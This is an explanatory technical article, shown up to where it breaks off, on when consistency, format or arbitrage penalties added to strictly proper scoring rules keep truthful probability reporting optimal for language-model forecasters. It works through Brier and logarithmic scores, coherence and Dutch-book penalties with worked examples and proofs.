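# When a consistency penalty added to a proper scoring rule keeps truthful reporting optimal

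## Scoring rules, coherent probabilities and the composite objective

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters, economists use them to find out what people believe, and machine-learning researchers use them as training objectives. The most useful rules are *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster maximizes its expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually holds.

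Some researchers who train language models to forecast now add a *consistency penalty* to the score. The penalty grows as the answers to related questions disagree with one another or with some chosen standard. The forecaster then minimises the sum of the score and the penalty, and the report that minimises this sum may differ from the one that minimises the score alone. Whether truthful reporting remains optimal depends on what the penalty measures and on what the forecaster believes.

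### Strict propriety

A forecaster believes that an event, such as rain tomorrow, has probability p and reports q. The outcome w is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the scoring rule S(q, w) gives the loss, so lower is better. The rule is strictly proper if, for every possible p, the expected loss is minimized only at q = p. It is proper if q = p always minimizes the expected loss, even if other reports tie with it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the field using this loss convention. Some of the older literature treats scores as rewards, which reverses the signs.

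The best-known rule comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing grading systems drove forecasters to "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they forecast something other than what they expected. His remedy was the squared error. For a single event the Brier score is

S(q, w) = (q − w)².

The forecaster expects w = 1 with probability p and w = 0 with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is

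p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the unique minimizer.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a numerical example using squared error, (q − w)², where q is the reported probability and w is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. The difference, 0.0025, is 0.05², the square of the gap between report and belief. Replacing squared error with absolute error, |q − w|, is enough to lose strict propriety. The expected loss for the same belief becomes 0.6 − 0.2q, which falls from 0.48 at the honest report of 0.6 to 0.47 at 0.65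 and is lowest at q = 1, so this person does best by claiming certainty.

The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Subtract the expected loss of the honest report, and what remains is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so this rule too is strictly proper.

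The two rules penalize the same error differently. Under the Brier score, a report that is off by 0.009 raises the expected loss by 0.000081 for any belief p. Under the logarithmic score (natural logarithms), the same error raises it by about 0.00017 if the belief is 0.6 and the report 0.609, but by about 0.014 if the belief is 0.01 and the report 0.001. This difference matters once a second term is added to the score, because the excess loss is then the only incentive to keep the report at p.

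In 1971, Leonard Savage made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability and represented each proper rule by a convex function. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, made that representation rigorous and extended it to general spaces of outcomes. For a single event, the convex function is minus the expected loss of an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability p. For the Brier score, this function is p² − p. The gap at p between this curve and its tangent at q is (q − p)², which is the extra expected loss from reporting q when one believes p.

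For several events, add up the losses. If the forecaster holds beliefs p₁, …, pₙ and reports q₁, …, qₙ, its expected total Brier loss is

Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

From here on, p and q stand for whole lists of probabilities. The first sum is the squared distance between report and belief, written ‖q − p‖², and the honest report q = p is again the only minimum. The events need not be independent, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

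### Possible worlds and coherent reports

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that exactly one of them must win. Either forecast could be sensible alone, but they add up to 120%, so they can't both be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this example with the Democratic and Republican parties as the candidates.

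Brier required the probabilities of the alternatives to sum to one, which kept them consistent. But as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, language models usually receive each question separately. Nothing in that arrangement makes their answers consistent with one another.

A *possible world* is one complete way for the listed events to turn out, in the form of a string of ones and zeros. The election has two: (1, 0), in which A wins, and (0, 1), in which B wins. A report is *coherent* if some single probability distribution over the possible worlds produces it. A distribution that gives A's victory probability a produces the report

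a × (1, 0) + (1 − a) × (0, 1) = (a, 1 − a).

The coherent set C is therefore the line segment q₁ + q₂ = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The report (0.6, 0.6) is incoherent because it lies off this segment.

The same construction works for any finite list of events. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, describes coherent degrees of belief as weighted averages of the possible worlds. Predd and colleagues describe C geometrically as the convex hull of the outcome vectors, the smallest convex shape containing them. Suppose the two events are "A wins by at least five points" and "A wins by at least one point". The possible worlds are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and C is the triangle in which the first probability does not exceed the second. If the two descriptions are instead paraphrases of the same event, the only possible worlds are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and C is the diagonal on which the two probabilities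 are equal.

The *projection* of an incoherent report is the coherent report closest to it. For the two candidates, the shortest route from (0.6, 0.6) to the line takes the surplus of 0.2 and subtracts half of it from each answer, which leads to (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Here are the total Brier losses of those two reports and of one more:

| Report | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins |
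|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The projection's loss is exactly 0.02 lower than the incoherent report's, whoever wins. Predd and colleagues prove more generally that, under any continuous, strictly proper rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower loss in every possible world, while no coherent forecast does. But a coherent report can still have a higher loss than an incoherent one. The report (0.1, 0.9) in the last row of the table is coherent, yet if A wins, its loss is about three times that of the incoherent (0.6, 0.6).

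Which coherent report is closest also depends on the scoring rule. For the report (0.9, 0.3), it is (0.8, 0.2) under squared distance and roughly (0.82, 0.18) under the logarithmic score's divergence. For (0.6, 0.6), the two agree because the example is symmetric.

The older argument for coherence rests on betting, and de Finetti (1937) helped found it in *La prévision*. It centers on the Dutch book, a set of bets at the forecaster's own probabilities on which the forecaster is sure to lose. De Finetti later studied the quadratic score, and Predd and colleagues credit him with the first work on forecasts that some other forecast beats in every world.

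### Why add a consistency term, and what "consistent" means

The main advantage of a consistency term is speed, because a program can compare a forecaster's answers with one another as soon as they arrive. Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until 2028, and a conditional question ("if A wins, will taxes rise?") never resolves if the condition fails. Paleka and colleagues therefore built 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. They also tested language-model forecasters on questions with known answers, and the less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some kinds of check, while others gave little signal. A correlation across forecasters does not imply that making one forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's answers to remove inconsistencies, its accuracy did not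 improve.

Yuan and colleagues had a related reason. They generated extra questions around each question in their data, such as its negation, but had no observed outcomes for these. Their Brier term therefore covers only the original questions, while their consistency term also covers the generated ones.

The word "consistent" can refer to different demands, each with its own penalty. It can mean that a forecaster's answers to related questions are coherent, in which case the penalty might be the squared distance from the report q to C. It can also mean that the forecaster agrees with another model, or with an earlier version of itself, whose answer is r. The penalty is then some distance between q and r. Forecasters can be coherent without agreeing, as when one reports (0.6, 0.4) and another reports (0.3, 0.7) and they disagree about who will win. They can also agree without being coherent,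 as when two models both report (0.6, 0.6). Yuan and colleagues use separate terms in their training loss, one for broken logical relations and another for distance from the forecast that their system started with.

People also call a forecaster consistent when its answer stays the same across wordings or across dates. Stability across wordings is part of coherence if the wordings mean the same thing, and it corresponds to the diagonal described above. Coherence does not require stability across dates, because the evidence can change. A forecaster that gave A 60% last week can give A 75% after a televised debate without contradicting itself. A penalty on the change would give it a reason to ignore the debate.

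### The composite objective

The composite objective is

L(q, w) = S(q, w) + λK(q),

where K is the penalty and λ, a number greater than zero, is its weight. If K depends on the report but not on the outcome, the expected composite loss under the Brier score is

‖q − p‖² + λK(q) + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Honesty is the unique best policy exactly when every other report q satisfies

‖q − p‖² > λ[K(p) − K(q)].

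The left side is the accuracy that the forecaster expects to lose by moving its report from p to q, and the right side is the penalty it avoids by doing so. For another strictly proper rule, the left side is that rule's excess loss. The question is for which beliefs p and penalties K the inequality holds for every q other than p. The belief may be coherent or, for a forecaster with limited computation, incoherent. Some penalties satisfy the inequality for every coherent belief at any weight, while others fail at any weight.

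The objective must include the score. If a forecaster of the two-candidate race minimises only the squared distance to C, every point on the line has a penalty of zero, so (0.7, 0.3) is no better than (0.1, 0.9), even if the forecaster believes that A will probably win.

So far p has been a forecaster's fixed belief, but the same algebra applies to training. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that p can instead be the distribution that generates the data, with q as the model's output. Strict propriety then means that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, only the true distribution minimizes the average score. If the objective includes a penalty, the inequality determines whether the minimum is still at the true distribution or only near it.

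A proof for one scoring rule may not carry over to another, even when both are strictly proper. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where the second term rewards correctness rather than consistency. They trained language models to give an answer and a confidence that it is correct. Their loss is the Brier score of the confidence, minus 1 if the answer is correct. An answer with probability p of being correct, reported honestly, has an expected loss of p(1 − p) − p = −p², so an answer more likely to be correct is always better. With the logarithmic score instead, a model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. That has a loss of zero, while an honestly reported answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected loss of about 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19.

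A small λ does not by itself keep truthful reporting optimal. Moving the report a small distance ε from p raises the expected Brier loss by only ε², because the expected score is flat at its minimum. If the penalty slopes downward at p in some direction open to the forecaster, the same move reduces the weighted penalty by an amount roughly proportional to ε. For small enough ε, this reduction exceeds the added Brier loss for any λ > 0. With such a penalty, a smaller λ moves the best report closer to p, but the two are equal only when λ = 0.

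## A penalty that is zero on every coherent report

Some consistency penalties apply only when a forecaster contradicts itself. Such a penalty, V(q), is never negative and equals zero at every report q in the coherent set C. The squared distance from q to C is one example. Under such a penalty, a forecaster whose belief is coherent does best by reporting that belief, whatever the weight λ.

### Why the honest report stays optimal

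Because p is coherent, V(p) = 0 and the honest report incurs no penalty. Under the Brier score, reporting q instead of p raises the expected composite loss by

‖q − p‖² + λV(q).

The first term is positive for every q ≠ p and the second is never negative, so for every λ ≥ 0 the sum is positive whenever q ≠ p, and p is the unique minimizer. The same argument works for any other strictly proper rule. It also doesn't require V to be smooth or convex, so V could be a constant penalty of 1 on every incoherent report.

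If the forecaster's belief p is coherent, the penalty V is already at its lowest value there, so adding it cannot move the best report away from p. A penalty that slopes downward at p would move the best report even at a tiny weight. If p is incoherent, V(p) may be positive, and the forecaster may then be able to reduce the penalty by reporting something other than p.

In the two-candidate race, a natural choice is V(q) = (q₁ + q₂ − 1)². Suppose the forecaster believes (0.6, 0.4).

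| Report | Added Brier loss | V(q) | Added composite loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.01λ |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.04λ |

The report (0.7, 0.3) is coherent but dishonest. Its penalty is zero, so only the Brier score makes it worse than the truth. Raising one answer by d and lowering the other by d adds 2d² to the loss for any λ, while raising both by d adds 2d²(1 + 2λ). At λ = 10, the misreport that changes the sum adds 21 times as much loss as the one that preserves it.

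The penalty doesn't move the minimum, but a large λ can slow gradient descent. With a fixed step size, the steps must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. At λ = 10 in this example, gradient descent converges only if the step size is below 1/21, and each step then removes less than a tenth of the error along the line q₁ + q₂ = 1. With λ = 0, a single step of size 1/2 would remove all of that error. The penalty can therefore slow learning about who will win, even though it doesn't depend on that part of the forecast.

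Many systems ask for one distribution over the candidates and rescale the answer so that it sums to one. Every report then has q₂ = 1 − q₁, so V is always zero and the penalty has no effect. Answers to separate questions can still contradict each other. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that A wins by at least five points and a 40% chance that A wins by at least one. Each answer sums to one with its own "no", but the two answers are incoherent. If q₁ and q₂ now denote these two probabilities, the penalty max(0, q₁ − q₂)² is 0.01 for this report and zero for every coherent one, so the same proof covers it.

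The proof assumes that the Brier score covers every question. If it covers only some of them, the honest report still minimizes the loss, but other reports may tie with it. Suppose the score covers only A's victory. The added loss is then

(q₁ − p₁)² + λ(q₁ + q₂ − 1)²,

which is zero only when q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₁. For any λ > 0, the penalty extends the incentive for honesty to the question without a score. The two margins of victory work out differently. If the score covers only the one-point question, the forecaster can give any probability from 0 to q₂ for the five-point question at no cost. Yuan and colleagues' generated questions, which have no observed outcomes, raise this issue in practice. A scored question fixes the best answer to its negation, but a weaker logical relation may only bound the answer to the generated question.

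### Why the penalty must be constant across coherent reports

Now take any penalty R(q) that depends on the report but not on the outcome, and let it have any sign and any shape. Suppose that, at some weight λ > 0, the composite objective is proper for every coherent belief. A forecaster who believes p then cannot gain by reporting another coherent vector q, so

λ[R(p) − R(q)] ≤ ‖p − q‖².

A forecaster who believes q cannot gain by reporting p, which gives the same inequality with p and q exchanged. Together they say that

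|R(p) − R(q)| ≤ ‖p − q‖²/λ.

At first sight this leaves R some room to vary. The reports (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a squared distance of 2, so at λ = 1 their penalties could apparently differ by as much as 2. But C is convex, so every point on the line between them is also a coherent belief, and the inequality holds for each short stretch of that line. Cut it into ten equal steps. Each step has a squared length of 0.02, so R can change by at most 0.02 per step and 0.2 in total. With a thousand steps the total is at most 0.002. With N steps between any p and q, the bound is

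N × ‖p − q‖²/(λN²) = ‖p − q‖²/(λN),

and N can be as large as we like. So R(p) = R(q), and R is constant on C.

The argument does not assume that R is continuous. The same reasoning proves that a function on an interval is constant if it satisfies a Hölder condition with an exponent above one. A smaller λ does not help, because it only scales the bound by a fixed factor. A penalty on confident forecasts, or on distance from another model's answer, varies within C, so some honest forecaster would do better by misreporting.

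The subdivision requires a continuous range of beliefs. Theorists sometimes restrict both beliefs and reports to a subset of the possible distributions, and Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, defines propriety for that case. Suppose that in the two-candidate race the only possible beliefs and reports are multiples of 0.1 that sum to one. The squared distance between neighbors such as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3) is 0.02, so R can change by up to 0.02/λ from each report to the next without making a misreport profitable. With whole percentages, this limit falls to 0.0002/λ per step.

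Savage's representation of proper rules by convex functions gives a second proof, which also works for other scores. For a single event, the Brier score corresponds to the curve p² − p, and the report q corresponds to the tangent at q, whose slope is 2q − 1. Adding λR(q) to the loss lowers that tangent by λR(q) without changing its slope. If the composite objective is proper, the lowered lines must all be tangents of one convex curve, whose slope at each q is 2q − 1. Only p² − p plus a constant has that slope everywhere, so R is constant.

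Under the logarithmic score, the same reasoning applies strictly between 0 and 1 but fails at the endpoints, where the loss can be infinite. Gneiting and Raftery had already extended the representation to infinite scores, and Waggoner showed more rigorously how to construct such rules from a convex function when there are finitely many outcomes. For example, if a forecaster who believes 0.99 is offered a bonus for reporting exactly 1, the expected logarithmic loss from that report is infinite, so no finite bonus makes it worthwhile. Under the Brier score, the same report raises the expected loss by only 0.0001, so any larger bonus is enough.

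Outside C, the penalty has more freedom. Let c be its constant value on C, and let d(q) be the distance from an incoherent report q to its projection. The forecaster most tempted by q is the one who believes that projection, and honesty is strictly better for it only if

R(q) > c − d(q)²/λ.

If this holds for every incoherent q and R is constant on C, the composite objective is strictly proper for coherent beliefs. An incoherent report can even receive a small bonus. The squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to C is 0.02, so at λ = 1 any bonus below 0.02 leaves honesty optimal, and the limit shrinks as λ grows. If honesty has to be optimal at every weight, R can never fall below c, and subtracting c leaves a penalty that is never negative and is zero on C. The penalties that keep honesty optimal at every weight are therefore exactly the penalties V described at the start, up to an added constant.

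### Penalties that depend on the outcome

A penalty T(q, w) that also depends on the outcome is itself a scoring rule, and the constancy condition does not apply to it. A lemma in *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) applies here instead. It states that a strictly proper rule plus any non-negative multiple of a proper rule is strictly proper. If a forecaster moves its report from p to q, its expected loss rises under the strictly proper rule and does not fall under the proper rule, so the sum rises.

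For coherent beliefs, V is a proper scoring rule because every honest report attains its minimum of zero, whatever the outcome. A proper penalty can also be positive for an honest report. For example, if the logarithmic score is added to the Brier score for a single event, an honest forecaster expects an extra loss of about 0.69 when it believes the event has probability 0.5, but only about 0.06 when it believes the probability is 0.99. The more uncertain forecaster expects a larger penalty but can't reduce it by reporting a different probability.

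*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) proposes such a penalty for machine-learning classifiers that assign probabilities to several classes, exactly one of which is correct. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Under the Brier score, a wrong prediction can have a lower loss than a correct one. The report (0.51, 0.49, 0) has a loss of 0.520 if the second class is correct, while (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has a loss of 0.653 even if the first class is correct. To prevent this, the paper adds a fixed penalty to the Brier or logarithmic score whenever the prediction is wrong. For the Brier score with three classes, the penalty is 2/3.

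A forecaster who honestly reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is wrong about the top class half the time, so its expected penalty is 0.333. The 2024 paper claimed that both penalized scores are strictly proper, but its proof relied on the assumption that the penalty doesn't change an honest forecaster's expected score. Ahmadian pointed out that this assumption holds only for a forecaster who is certain, and gave a proof based on the lemma.

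The new proof requires every report to select exactly one class. When several classes tie for the highest probability, any rule that picks one of them from the report alone will do, such as choosing the one listed first. If the forecaster believes the selected class has probability pₖ, the expected penalty is λ(1 − pₖ), which is lowest when the selected class is one the forecaster considers most likely. The honest report always selects such a class, so the penalty is proper. It is not strictly proper, because (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) selects the same class as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and receives the same penalty. The Brier score distinguishes between them, and the sum is strictly proper for every λ.

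Other ways of handling ties can destroy this property. For the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the published penalty of 2/3, the expected total losses are:

| Treatment of ties | Honest report | Uniform report (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| First listed class wins | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Every tied class counts as predicted | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| No tied class counts as predicted | 0.953 | 1.333 |

If every tied class counts as predicted, the uniform report is never counted as wrong. Its expected Brier loss is only 0.0467 higher than the truthful report's, and it avoids an expected penalty of λ/2, so it scores better than the truthful report once λ exceeds about 0.093. The published penalty is about seven times this threshold.

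The forecaster can raise the Brier loss even less by reporting (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which ties only the two leading classes. This adds 0.02 to the expected Brier loss and lowers the expected penalty from 0.5λ to 0.2λ, so it beats the truthful report at any λ above 0.067. The threshold is close to zero when the two leading classes are nearly equal. A forecaster who believes (0.41, 0.39, 0.2) can report the same tie, adding 0.0002 to the expected Brier loss and lowering the expected penalty by 0.39λ. For any positive λ, some beliefs are close enough to a tie that misreporting lowers the expected total loss.

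Counting every tie as wrong creates a problem for forecasters whose beliefs are tied. Someone who believes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and reports it incurs the full penalty λ whatever the outcome. Reporting (0.401, 0.399, 0.2) instead raises the expected Brier loss by 0.000002 but cuts the expected penalty from λ to 0.6λ. Any smaller nonzero change in the same direction does better still, so this forecaster has no best report.

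The code released with the penalized scores credits every tied class. Ahmadian argues that this did not affect the reported experiments, because a trained network's real-valued outputs almost never tie exactly. Ties can still occur at the start of training, when outputs saturate, or in low-precision arithmetic. Breaking ties by a fixed class order removes the problem.

Strict propriety does not determine how large the penalty should be. For three classes, any penalty above 1/6 ensures that every correct prediction scores better than every wrong one, so the published value is four times that threshold. The released code averages the squared errors over the classes instead of summing them, which makes the penalty equivalent to 2 on the summed scale for three classes and 12 for 13 classes. With 13 classes, the Brier loss of a correct prediction never exceeds 0.923. If ties were broken in a fixed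 order, the score would still be strictly proper, but in practice it would rank models almost entirely by their number of errors.

### A format reward in a trained forecaster

A similar argument appears in *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to search for news and forecast events. The model forecasts the same event on several dates. In one version it keeps a notebook of its current probabilities and evidence, which it receives on the next date. Its reward is the negative Brier score plus a format reward, which is zero when the output passes every check and negative otherwise, so the equivalent loss is the Brier score plus a nonnegative penalty.

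Some checks require the answer to be valid JSON with numeric probabilities that sum to between 0.95 and 1.05. Others test the notebook's structure and whether it agrees with the forecast. The instructions require the notebook and the forecast to give identical probabilities. In the version without a notebook, the penalty for failing each of the three answer checks is 1/3. With a notebook, the penalty for failing each answer or notebook check is 1/6. Calling a tool that does not exist carries a smaller penalty.

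Before computing the Brier score, the program sets negative entries to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. An answer of (0.66, 0.44) therefore fails the sum check but receives the same Brier score as (0.6, 0.4). The sum penalty gives the model a reason to write entries that sum to one, but it doesn't change which forecast is optimal.

The notebook check has a similar effect. The model writes the forecast and the updated notebook together, so it can make them agree at any probability. The notebook isn't scored directly against outcomes, but if it matches an honest forecast, it contains the honest probabilities too. If the forecast instead had to match the previous date's notebook, the model would have a reason to ignore new evidence.

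Ye and colleagues argue that the format reward leaves the forecasting optimum unchanged. A policy's total reward can't exceed its forecasting reward, which in turn can't exceed the best attainable forecasting reward. If some policy attains that best forecasting reward and also passes every check, its total reward equals the best forecasting reward. Any policy that maximizes total reward must then also forecast optimally and pass every check.

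The proof assumes that such a policy exists. This is reasonable for an idealized forecaster, since any distribution can be written as JSON and copied into a notebook. A real model with limited capacity might face a tradeoff. Suppose its best forecasting policy has an average Brier loss of 0.60 but fails one answer check in a tenth of its forecasts, with a penalty of 1/3 each time, for a total loss of about 0.633. A policy with a Brier loss of 0.62 and perfect formatting would have a lower total loss, even though its forecasts are worse. Ye and colleagues also caution that the format reward can change the gradients during training, and that total reward can improve without the forecasts improving.

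The training algorithm can shift the target even when the objective is proper. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the sampled forecasts cluster tightly around that value. Their Brier scores vary about four times as much when the event does not happen as when it does, so the division gives that outcome about a quarter of its proper weight. In a large group, the next update pushes the forecasts toward about 0.94. Ye and colleagues subtract the average but omit the division, which preserves the expected direction of the score's gradient when the evidence is held fixed.

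They also tested a logarithmic reward, but it is not exactly proper. To keep it finite, they set a floor of 0.001, so any lower probability for the actual outcome is treated as 0.001. If a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.0005, reporting 0.0005 and reporting zero both give a loss of about 6.91 when the event happens. When it does not happen, reporting zero gives a slightly lower loss, so the forecaster does better by reporting zero. This is also true for beliefs somewhat above the floor. At a belief of 0.002, the expected loss is 0.0144 for the honest report and 0.0138 for a report of zero, and honesty becomes the better choice only at about 0.0027. The main experiments avoid this problem by using the Brier score, which needs no floor.

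## Arbitrage penalties computed from guaranteed profit

An arbitrage penalty measures how incoherent a forecaster's stated probabilities are. It equals the largest profit that an *arbitrageur*, an imagined bettor, can guarantee by betting against those probabilities, whatever the outcome.

If the forecaster accepts bets of any size at its stated probabilities, every Dutch book yields unlimited profit, since doubling the bets doubles the winnings. The penalty would then be infinite for any incoherent report, however small the error. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) avoids this by capping the total size of the bets, while Paleka and colleagues let the price move against the bettor.

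### Capping the bets

One unit of a bet on event i costs qᵢ and pays 1 if the event happens. The arbitrageur buys bᵢ units, where a negative number means selling. In world w its profit is Σbᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ), and Andrews defines the penalty as

G(q) = max over b of min over w of Σbᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ), subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Finding the largest guaranteed profit is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. The solution is the largest t such that some set of bets earns at least t in every possible world.

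In the two-candidate race with the report (0.6, 0.6), the arbitrageur sells half a unit on each candidate and collects 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Exactly one candidate wins, so the arbitrageur pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.1. If there were three candidates, each with a reported probability of 0.4, the arbitrageur would sell a third of a unit on each, collect 0.4, pay out 0.333 and keep about 0.067.

No other bets on the two candidates guarantee more than 0.1. Any coherent report c is a weighted average of the possible worlds, and averaging the arbitrageur's profit with the same weights gives Σbᵢ(cᵢ − qᵢ). The profit in the worst world cannot exceed this average. Since the bets total at most one unit, the average cannot exceed the largest gap |cᵢ − qᵢ|. For the coherent report (0.5, 0.5), the gap from (0.6, 0.6) is 0.1 on each event.

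Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that the arbitrageur can always reach this limit if c is the coherent report that makes the largest gap as small as possible. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, which allows one to swap the maximum over bets with the minimum over probability distributions. Therefore

G(q) = min over c in C of maxᵢ |cᵢ − qᵢ|.

A penalty of 0.03 means making the report coherent requires moving at least one answer by 3 percentage points, and no answer has to move further.

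By de Finetti's theorem, a list of probabilities q avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability distribution produces it, that is, when q lies in C. Every set of bets then has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set can make money in every world. If q lies outside C, a flat boundary separates q from C because C is convex, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the stakes of a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit G is therefore zero on C and positive everywhere else, so using it as the penalty V keeps honesty optimal for coherent beliefs at any weight.

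G depends only on the largest gap, so it doesn't change when a forecaster reduces a smaller one. Suppose a forecaster reports (0.6, 0.6) for one race and (0.55, 0.55) for an unrelated race. G is 0.1 for the four reports together, and it remains 0.1 if the forecaster corrects the second pair. During training, the penalty would not reward correcting that pair until the gap in the first had shrunk to the same size.

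The time needed to solve the program grows polynomially with the number of events and worlds, but the number of worlds can grow quickly, and twenty logically unrelated events have more than a million possible worlds. Andrews suggests starting from a list of mutually exclusive outcomes and building the events from it, so that their logical relations are known in advance. He also suggests asking each question in several wordings and counting disagreements between the answers as incoherence.

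### Letting the price move

Paleka and colleagues instead treat the forecaster as a market maker whose opening prices are its report q. The arbitrageur moves the prices to a new report a. Once the outcome is known, it receives the loss of the old report minus the loss of the new one. The penalty is the improvement that it can guarantee:

M(q) = max over a of min over w of [S(q, w) − S(a, w)].

The experiments use the logarithmic score, although the definition allows any proper score. M has the same units as the score, so at λ = 1 the composite objective counts twice the loss that someone could have removed without knowing the outcome.

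For an event and its negation, the formula is short. The arbitrageur replaces the two answers with a and 1 − a. Under the logarithmic score its profit is

log(a/q₁) + log(a/(1 − q₂)) if the event happens, and

log((1 − a)/(1 − q₁)) + log((1 − a)/q₂) if it does not.

Raising a increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. This happens when the odds a/(1 − a) are the geometric mean of the odds that the two answers imply for the event. Substituting that value gives

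M(q) = −2 log(√(q₁(1 − q₂)) + √((1 − q₁)q₂)).

For (0.6, 0.6), the arbitrageur moves to (0.5, 0.5) and guarantees a profit of about 0.041.

With the Brier score, M is the squared distance from q to its projection c. To prove this, write c as a weighted average of the possible worlds and use the weights as probabilities. The expected loss of any report a is then ‖a − c‖² plus a constant, so the arbitrageur's expected profit is

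‖q − c‖² − ‖a − c‖².

This is at most ‖q − c‖², and the profit in the worst world cannot be higher than the expected profit. The arbitrageur reaches the limit by choosing a = c, because in every world w

‖q − w‖² − ‖c − w‖² = ‖q − c‖² + 2(q − c)·(c − w).

The last term is never negative. If it were, a small step from c toward w would stay inside the convex set C and come closer to q, so c would not be the closest point. For (0.6, 0.6) the guaranteed profit is 0.02, the same amount by which (0.5, 0.5) scored better than that report, whoever won.

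The three calculations can rank the same errors differently. In the table below, the total for each of the last two reports differs from 1 by 0.1.

| Report on an event and its negation | Capped bets, G | Brier score, M | Logarithmic score, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| (0.89, 0.01) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.057 |

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving a statement and its negation probabilities of (0.89, 0.01) is more than five times as large as the penalty for (0.5, 0.6). Paleka and colleagues consider this an advantage. In (0.89, 0.01), the first answer implies an 11% chance of the negation, while the second gives it 1%. Those two probabilities differ far more in odds than 50% and 60% do.

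### Conditional questions and noisy answers

Paleka and colleagues apply the metric to ten kinds of logical relation, three of which involve conditional probabilities. The first requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both A and B. The second extends this product to three events. The third, the "expected evidence" check, requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B.

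The set of consistent answers to these questions is not convex. For the first relation, the answers (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) are both consistent. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), is inconsistent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The proof that the Brier version equals a squared distance relies on convexity, so it does not apply here.

The definition of M still works if a conditional question earns no score when its condition fails, as Paleka and colleagues assume. For the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of both A and B, they derive a closed form that depends only on the product of the first two answers and on the third. The formula is the same as for two different answers to one question. For the inconsistent average above, M is about 0.0098. An honest forecaster with coherent beliefs still incurs no penalty, because it expects every arbitrageur to break even at best. If the forecaster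 is certain that the condition will fail, the Brier score gives it no reason to state any particular conditional probability. Otherwise, honesty remains the only optimum.

In practice, a model may say 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a set of answers as a failure only when M reaches 0.01, roughly the value for (0.5, 0.6). They also use a second, "frequentist" metric, which divides the inconsistency by the sampling error one would expect from a forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often each event occurs. For an event and its negation it is

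|q₁ + q₂ − 1| / √(q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. They set the failure threshold at 0.129, based on 400 simulations and a 99% confidence interval, so (0.5, 0.59) narrowly passes with 0.128. A training penalty could use the continuous metric or start only at the threshold, since both versions are zero on coherent reports.

### How incoherent language models are

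Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program to compare 15 language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. From these ranges they formed 14 events, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" and "the return does not fall in the lowest range". Each model answered each question in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers.

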